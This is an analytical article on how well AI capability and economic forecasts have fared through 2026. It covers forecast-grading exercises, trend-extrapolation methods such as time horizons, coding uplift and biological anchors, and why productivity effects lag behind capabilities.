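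The record can't go down, so these forecasts will turn out either about right or too low. Todd's forecast of six hours looked on track in October. Superforecasters, who expected slower progress than experts did in 2022, now give slightly earlier dates. Their median for an eight-hour time horizon is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Their median for AGI is 2047, compared with 2050 for experts.

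### AI 2027 and other published forecasts

Some forecasters have published detailed predictions under their own names and then graded them. The best known of these predictions is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Many of its predictions are numbers that anyone can check, such as benchmark scores and computing power.

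Events have moved at about 70–90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, according to its authors' estimate, which Todd cites. At 75%, an event the scenario placed 12 months after publication would happen after 16. The estimate depends on which predictions they include and how they average them. Their first grading, which covered only 2025, gave a lower figure of about 65%. The scenario was too early about China, where it had the government merging the country's AI projects into one by mid-2026, which has not happened.

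This is a good score for such an aggressive scenario, and it is what one would expect if the authors' actual beliefs were about right. At the time of publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Progress that runs a little behind the scenario may therefore still match their median forecasts.

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, made ten predictions in January 2026 about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five fields, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do and a harder one she thought had about a 20% chance. She scored the predictions in August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

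| Field | Task at 80% | By August | Task at 20% | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
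| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

The last entry is only "arguably" done because AI had found the mathematics but perhaps could not yet write it up well enough. Cotra's overall impression was that AI was passing her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The count supports this only weakly. Her ten probabilities add up to an expected five tasks done by the end of December, or about three by mid-August at an even rate, and AI had done three or four by then. The differences between fields are more informative, with mathematics well ahead of her expectations and logistics roughly on track.

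The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has the longest record of this kind. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Of the 69 graded since 2018, the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Its predictions about research and the AI industry were more accurate than those about geopolitics or investment.

The forecasters' 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because they didn't attach probabilities to their predictions and they grade themselves. They say that most of the predictions were of unlikely events, for which 48% would be very good. They attribute their misses more to timing than to direction, and their predictions were often too early. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. They marked this as a miss a year later, but it then came true.

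### Was nearly everyone too slow?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the past 18 months. He says superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. In his account, mostly only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. He writes that a person who heard a leader say "six months" and assumed six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

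The tournament, the December 2024 survey and LEAP's benchmark forecasts all underestimated AI progress, in some cases by a huge margin. But it is too strong to say that nearly everyone underestimated it. AI Digest's respondents were about right on two of five benchmarks and too optimistic on a third. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who don't run an AI company, predicted slightly faster progress than occurred.

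The case for the leaders is weaker. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four of them as missed. Three of the four came from company leaders:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
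- Sam Altman of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

In the fourth forecast, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The only correct forecast was that an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

This doesn't establish a 20% success rate for company leaders, because the site picks the loudest predictions and five is a very small sample. The site also grades against a deadline, so it would count a claim that came true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd's rule might pass it. That leniency is also a weakness, since the rule lets a leader be wrong by a factor of three, and Todd proposed it after seeing the results. Applied to the leaders who put AGI one to four years away, the rule gives a range of one to twelve years. Nobody can say whether Musk missed by months or by decades, because "smarter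 than any human" has no agreed test.

The choice of questions probably matters most. Forecasters like questions with clear answers, which for AI mostly means benchmarks in mathematics and programming, the subjects in which AI has improved fastest. Cotra says she chose many of the tasks on her own list because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Organising a wedding is harder to specify, and in August AI was nowhere near able to do it. AI also still couldn't fold laundry when Alexander scored the 2016 survey in 2023, though the forecast date had passed. If more of the questions had been about tasks like these, forecasters would have appeared to underestimate AI progress by less.

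Scoring forecasts before the year ends also makes underestimates easier to detect than overestimates. A forecast for the end of 2026 is clearly too low once AI passes the predicted score, but nobody can be sure it was too high until January. Cotra scored her forecasts in August and Todd scored his in October, before some of the overestimates could have shown up.

With those allowances, Todd is right about mathematics and programming in 2025 and 2026. For everyday work that has no automatic check, too few forecasts have been scored to judge with much confidence whether he is right.

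### From short-range accuracy to long-range dates

The people who did best on these questions have not so far agreed about the long run, so others can't simply adopt their dates. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between short-range accuracy and views on the long-run risks to humanity was close to zero. AI Digest's survey offers a more direct test of views on dates. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant.

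One reason forecasts of AI timing differ is that people who agree about benchmarks can disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median forecast for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is over how far a high benchmark score shows that AI is close to doing a whole job, which another year of correct benchmark forecasts would not settle.

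How far to move a long-range date therefore depends on what the forecaster thinks stands in the way of AGI. Suppose someone put AGI ten years away in January 2026 and now accepts that AI is passing milestones 30–50% faster than expected. If those milestones are steps toward AGI, and the faster pace lasts, ten years becomes roughly seven or eight. If the main obstacle is something benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability over months of work, the date should hardly move. Cotra's short-range forecasts were mostly too cautious, but she declines to automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes.

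The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%. A yes would be much stronger evidence for the experts' forecast (9 to 1) than a no would be for the superforecasters' (99 to 91).

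## Why the date of an AI capability is hard to predict

Most quantitative forecasts of AI capabilities now use the same basic method. The forecaster picks a measure of progress, estimates its current value and growth rate, and extends the trend until it reaches a level that would mean the capability has arrived. If the measure doubles at a steady rate, the wait is

doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current value)

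The date is easy to calculate from a trend, but the measure, the starting value, the growth rate, the threshold and the assumption of steady doubling can each be wrong. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk error ranges for cost trends allow for shocks and a poorly estimated slope, but not for a badly chosen measure or threshold.

### A simple forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) makes this forecast using coding uplift, or how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so the forecast assumes uplift minus one grows exponentially.

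In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x when the Automated Coder arrives, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.25 doublings, which is about 21 months. The other rows below each change one of these inputs.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
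| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Threshold is 10x | 3.17 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Threshold is 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

The threshold matters least of the three inputs here, because doubling it delays the forecast date by only one doubling time, or about five months. Errors in the other two can compound. Starting from 1.2x with an eight-month doubling time gives a date of early 2031, while starting from 4x with a 3.5-month doubling time gives May 2027.

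### How little is known about uplift

Most of those alternative inputs come from real estimates. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff gave answers with a geometric mean of 4x. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement in between.

Staff surveys are weak evidence. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of the company's survey on model use, and noted that it had struggled to get calibrated answers to such questions in its own earlier research. Counting code has problems too. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective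 output. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Estimates of the growth rate rely on even less data. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25x and then, seven months later, at 4x. Uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly in deference to two other researchers who think growth is slower.

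The project reasonably argues that even if staff exaggerate, the trend is informative as long as they don't exaggerate more over time. But the two surveys aren't very comparable. The first figure is a median for people chosen because they were among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. A growth rate calculated from these two figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

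### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast shows how much one growth rate can matter. Her "biological anchors" method used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She then estimated when developers would have that much. She counted effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

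Nobody can yet check the Bio Anchors forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, but its date now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the premises impressively correct and the conclusion about twenty years too late. Computing power grew much as Cotra expected, but algorithms improved far faster than she expected.

Changing only the assumed rate of algorithmic progress can move a forecast by more than a decade. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2020 a capability is 40 doublings of effective compute away and that computing power doubles every year. If algorithms double in efficiency every 30 months, they add 0.4 doublings a year, for a total of 1.4, and the capability arrives in about 29 years, in 2049. If they double in efficiency every eight months, the total is 2.5 doublings a year and the capability arrives in 16 years, in 2036.

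Cotra took her figure for algorithmic progress from a study by Hernandez and Brown and rounded it down. Astral Codex Ten later defended this choice on the grounds that no other study was available at the time. But a growth rate from a single study needed a wide range around it, and over thirty years that range should have made the early end of the forecast much earlier. By 2022, Cotra had moved her forecast to 2040.

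Later models of the same kind have had the same trouble. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which also starts from the brain, gave a date of 2040 when he built it. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with updated inputs his model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Time horizons

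Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project mainly extrapolated METR's time horizons, which are easier to measure than uplift. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the AI on each task several times, and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from how long the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the human task time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

An AI with a two-hour time horizon can still fail at work that takes a person two hours. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the agent always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the project, as a freelancer might be. METR's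 software can score most of the tasks automatically, and AI agents do worse on messier work.

The choice of tasks and success rate can therefore greatly change the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, the 50% time horizon will be years to decades for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the prediction is hours or days. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude is 3.3 doublings, which take a little over a year if the time horizon doubles every four months.

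In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI kept improving exponentially on some measures but was weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. If an Automated Coder has to decide what is worth building, a date extrapolated from checkable tasks will be too early.

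Time horizons have also become hard to measure. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By early March METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she thought her forecast was much too low. However, METR's 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, forecasters were unsure of the starting point by more than a year. METR had too few long tasks, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

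For the AI Futures Project, the biggest weakness is that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In the December 2025 version of its forecast, Kokotajlo's median estimate of that horizon was three years of work at 80% reliability, and Eli Lifland's was about 125 years. These estimates are 5.4 doublings apart, so at the 5.5-month doubling time both used, a steady trend would take 30 months to get from one to the other.

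### Revenue

The project's third measure is the yearly revenue of the leading AI company. The project relates this revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. So far revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, and the index is rising by about 15 points a year.

The forecast gives revenue less weight than uplift because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The relationship between revenue and capability may not stay exponential, and it is unclear how much revenue an Automated Coder would imply. Revenue growth is expected to slow soon, so the forecast uses a rate of five to seven times a year instead of ten.

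The choice of period also matters a lot. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) finds that the combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. At those rates, a tenfold increase would take 24, 18 or 13 months. Part of the acceleration comes from adding the companies together. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total speeds up as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company grows faster.

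All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out the results, so the agreement struck him and made him somewhat more confident. It is probably only weak evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift inputs. The full versions of the three methods also share one projection of computing power, so an error in it would shift all three dates together.

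### S-curves and faster-than-exponential curves

Benchmark scores can't pass 100%, so they tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A standard model gives the chance that an AI answers a question correctly as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the AI's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. Take a benchmark whose questions all have the same difficulty, with a equal to 1, and an AI whose ability rises by one unit every six months. Starting three units below the questions' difficulty, it scores 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%.

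Ability improves at a constant rate, but a forecaster who sees only the first two scores, 5% and 12%, and adds seven points each time will predict 26% for the fourth test instead of 50%. Another who sees 27% and then 50% will get the next score right and then predict 96% and 119%. Forecasters can avoid these errors by extrapolating ability instead of scores, but they need new benchmarks to measure it once models score near the maximum on the old ones. Sarma and colleagues note that this often happens to leading benchmarks within two years.

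METR fits an exponential to time horizons, which are not capped at 100%. It rejects an S-curve because growth shows no sign of slowing yet. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The AI Futures Project mostly uses a faster-than-exponential curve. To see why, suppose a person's performance on a task starts at 0 and rises by one point per hour of work. An AI starts at 10, because it knows so much, but gains fewer points per hour. The AI's time horizon is the number of hours the person needs to catch up.

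| AI's gain per hour | Person catches up after |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours |
| 0.25 | 13 hours |
| 0.5 | 20 hours |
| 0.75 | 40 hours |
| 1 | never |

On one view, equal improvements in an AI produce larger and larger jumps in its time horizon, until the last improvement makes the horizon infinite. The reasoning is that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length must have an infinite time horizon, so the trend has to bend upwards at some point.

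One reader of the AI Futures Project objected that an AI would be superhuman well before that. A software engineer might spend ten years of a career actually writing software, so an AI that could reliably do ten-year tasks would already be more capable than any individual. The trend could stay exponential well past that point, just as chess programs kept improving steadily after they overtook people. Kokotajlo still prefers the faster curve, but accepts that an exponential with a lower threshold is a reasonable alternative.

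The two curves give very different dates. If ten doublings take five months each, the wait is 50 months. If the first takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait is 33 months. For twenty doublings, the waits are 100 and 44 months.

### The change of trend in 2024

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Ten doublings would take almost six years at 210 days each, but less than four at 135. The early evidence for a faster trend rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, but METR's revised task suite confirmed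 the trend in January 2026.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight shapes of curve to earlier data on each of four measures, then checked how well they predicted later results. Three of the measures had accelerated. The best fit for these was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress was two to three times faster with reasoning models. But several curves that keep accelerating did almost as well, so the researchers could not settle on one growth rate.

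The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts and no outside tools, so recent training methods may have helped less. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

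Forecasters disagreed about whether the faster trend would last. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought it more likely that progress would slow again, because companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and couldn't keep scaling it as fast once it made up most of their training. Others could read the same data as a permanently faster trend, or as the start of the upward bend in a faster-than-exponential curve. With his other inputs fixed, Kokotajlo's model put the arrival of an Automated Coder in 2029 with a faster-than-exponential curve and in 2034 with an exponential one. An exponential curve with the recent four-month doubling time gave 2030.

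### When AI speeds up AI research

All the calculations so far take the growth rate from past progress, which came mostly from human researchers. If AI now does part of their work, the rate may increase. But each new improvement may also be harder to find than the last.

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

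For growth in effective compute to double, researchers' productivity must much more than double, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose that 40% of this growth used to come from more computing power and 60% from better algorithms. If computing power grows as before, algorithms must contribute 160% of the original total instead of 60%, which is 2.7 times as much. Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, which need computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must be 2.7², or about seven, times as productive.

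Cotra's own range is four to nine times at the start of the acceleration. She raises it to about ten times today, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, which is consistent with that, but such reports are no more reliable here than in the coding surveys.

Whether research keeps speeding up depends on whether AI improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems. The AI Futures Project's December model simulated progress after AI takes over all AI research, assuming that further gains come only from better judgement about which experiments to run. With the median inputs, each doubling of AI's speed-up to research took 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations each took less time. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 45 months when each is 20% longer than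 the last, and 17 months when each is 30% shorter. Both cases are consistent with the same progress to date.

METR's estimate is quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason for the drop is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. METR also says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI.

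### Does frequent revision mean the forecasts are bad?

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts four times in a year.

| Revision | Change in dates | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3–5 years later for full automation of coding | A new model, with less help from AI in AI research |
| April 2026 | About 18 months earlier | Faster growth in time horizons and a lower threshold |
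| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | AI likely to take over AI research in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

Very little of the December change came from new evidence. With median inputs, the forecast for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Slower-than-expected growth in time horizons accounted for 0.6 of those five years. About two years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could automate coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research and had a bug.

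Data played a larger part in the April revision, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and he lowered his threshold from three years of work to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Assuming simple exponential growth from 1.5 hours and a 2,000-hour working year, these changes shorten the wait from 66 months to about 42, mostly because of the faster doubling. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

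After the December revision, one reader told the project that a delay from 2027 to 2031 "makes me lose some trust in your forecasting capabilities". The reader was partly confusing the most likely year with the median. When *AI 2027* came out, the median was 2028 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland.

A sound forecast may still need revision. Forecasters who already know which way next quarter's evidence will change their estimate should change it now, so good revisions are hard to predict. Estimates can also change automatically. If a forecaster gives the event the same 10% chance every year, the median date moves a year later with each year that passes without the event.

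There is, however, a limit to how much a well-calibrated forecaster should move. For the probability that something happens by a fixed deadline, the squares of all the changes made until the answer is known should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. From 50%, that total is 0.25, which allows 25 changes of ten percentage points but fewer than three of thirty. A forecaster who regularly exceeds the limit is overreacting to news. One year of revisions is too short to test this properly, especially as the milestones have changed.

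The November revision suggests that the forecasts were too narrow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. If METR's lower figure for all developers is closer to the truth, the same 80% share implies a factor of only about 1.3, which would have been less surprising. But if 1.7 is right, AI's help with research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and the December model probably reduced its role too much.

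In August, Lifland and Brendan Halstead had adjusted for unknown errors in the model by moving their dates later. Halstead, for example, cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. The next surprise favored earlier dates. Kokotajlo's adjustment in December 2025 suited unknown errors better, because he kept his median and raised the chances of both a very early and a very late arrival.

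## Why economic effects arrive at a different time from capabilities

Someone could correctly forecast when AI will be able to do a job and still not know when that will affect the economy. Many economists expect a long delay because electricity and computers both took decades to raise productivity. But AI companies' sales have grown much faster than most forecasters expected. The timing therefore depends a good deal on which economic effect is being forecast.

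### From a working system to a national statistic

In the earlier example of an AI that handles insurance claims, suppose a clerk needs 30 minutes for a claim and the AI needs a few seconds (these numbers are invented). In theory, the work goes hundreds of times faster.

Errors remove most of that gain. If the AI gets each of twenty steps right 99% of the time, it gets the whole claim right only 82% of the time, so the insurer pays clerks to check its work. If checking takes nine minutes and a clerk has to redo one claim in five, the average claim takes 15 minutes, half as long as it took without the AI.

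The insurer must then decide whether 15 minutes of a clerk's time is worth more than the AI costs to run. Engineers have to connect the AI to an old claims database, and clerks have to learn which of its mistakes to look for. A regulator may want a named person to answer for every rejected claim. None of these steps has to take long, but different people have to approve each one.

Next, the insurer has to reorganise the work. If claims take up 40% of its staff's hours, halving the time spent on claims frees 20% of those hours. Productivity rises only if the insurer employs fewer people or uses the freed hours to produce something else. If a quarter of insurers do this, and insurance accounts for 2% of the country's working hours, the country needs 0.1% fewer hours for the same output.

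The insurers' gain is too small to see in the official figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put US productivity growth over the four quarters of 2025 at 2.8%, and Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* gives the later figure as 2.5%. That revision of 0.3 percentage points is three times the size of the insurers' gain.

### Electricity and computers

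The best-known historical case is the electrification of American factories, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached half about two decades later. Manufacturing productivity began to grow rapidly in the 1920s, about forty years after the stations opened.

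Much of David's explanation concerns factory buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shaft and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little about how the work was done.

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then build on a single floor, place machines in the order the work required, and stop one without stopping the rest. They needed a new factory to get the full benefit, but the old ones were still making money. Electricity also had to get cheaper, and engineers had to learn the new designs. David calculated that the growth in electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration in the 1920s.

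Paul David wrote about electricity to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US labour productivity grew by roughly 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year until about 2004. Intel had started selling microprocessors in 1971, about 24 years before the faster growth began.

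These are only two cases, and people tell them so often partly because the delays were so long.

### The productivity J-curve

Statisticians count a new factory as investment in the national accounts. When a company's staff spend months redesigning procedures, cleaning up data and retraining each other, statisticians count the hours but mostly miss what those hours produced. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, works out the consequences of this gap.

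Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. For two years, five of them stop production work to rebuild the company's processes around AI. Assume this rebuilding work is worth as much as the units they would have made, and that the new processes add two units a year from year 3.

| Year | Recorded output | Output including new processes | Recorded productivity growth | True growth |
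|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 95 | 100 | −5% | 0% |
| 2 | 95 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 102 | 102 | +7.4% | +2% |
| 4 | 102 | 102 | 0% | 0% |

Recorded productivity falls in year 1, though nobody has become worse at their job. In year 3 it jumps, mostly because five people have gone back to production. On a graph, recorded productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

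Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, has the same problem. Statisticians eventually measure the extra output but not the processes behind it, so they overstate TFP growth. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that correcting for the unrecorded investment that accompanied computer hardware and software would put US TFP 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

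A J-curve could be hiding large gains from AI today only if companies were doing much more of this unrecorded work each year. US output is about $33 trillion a year, so hiding one percentage point of growth would take roughly $330 billion more unrecorded work than the year before. Hiding another point the next year would take another increase of the same size. Data centre spending doesn't count towards these increases, because the national accounts already include it.

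Companies may be doing that much unrecorded work, but weak productivity figures fit both the J-curve and the simpler view that AI isn't yet helping much. Better data on how many hours companies spend rebuilding their processes would help tell the two apart.

### Revenue came early

In early 2025, respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast the combined annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI calls this the survey's most striking result. The median forecast was too low even though most respondents expected human-level AI within 15 years.

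An outdated starting figure and underestimated growth contributed about equally to the error. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the old figure, but it grew to about 4.8 times the newer one.

Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was around $65 billion, although events overall have moved more slowly than in the scenario. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by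 the end of December may be too high.

Revenue can arrive this early because a customer can subscribe to an AI service in an afternoon, without rebuilding anything. The sale counts as revenue whether the customer saves a thousand hours or never uses the service.

AI companies' revenue is also small compared with the economy. If all $100 billion had come from American customers, it would equal 0.3% of US output. If each dollar bought three dollars' worth of work, customers would gain a net 0.6% of output, spread over the several years in which sales grew. AI companies can therefore beat revenue forecasts without much visible effect on national productivity.

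### Who uses AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by late 2026, the Census Bureau's survey showed 25.0% of US businesses using AI and 28.2% expecting to use it within six months. Businesses had underestimated how many of them would adopt AI, as their answers six months earlier implied that only about 22.7% would be using it by then.

Other measures give much higher figures, mainly because they count different things.

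- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI.
- More than half of US businesses paid for an AI product in September, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, who may not be typical.

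The Census figure is low partly because most businesses are tiny. About 41% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI by October (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

Willison also shows that a change in a survey's wording can easily look like a change in the economy. In September 2025, a chart based on the Census survey seemed to show AI use at large companies declining to about 12%. In November the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a company used AI in "producing goods or services" and asked about "any of its business functions" instead. By February the figure for large companies was around 30%. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence", which may affect the answers.

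All these figures count a company that uses AI a little the same as one that uses it for everything. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Some forecasters also underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Todd writes that most LEAP panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

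### Productivity

Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

Even if the executives are right about the next three years, the effect they predict is less than half a percentage point a year. It would matter a lot over a decade, but in any one year it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary data revisions and the business cycle.

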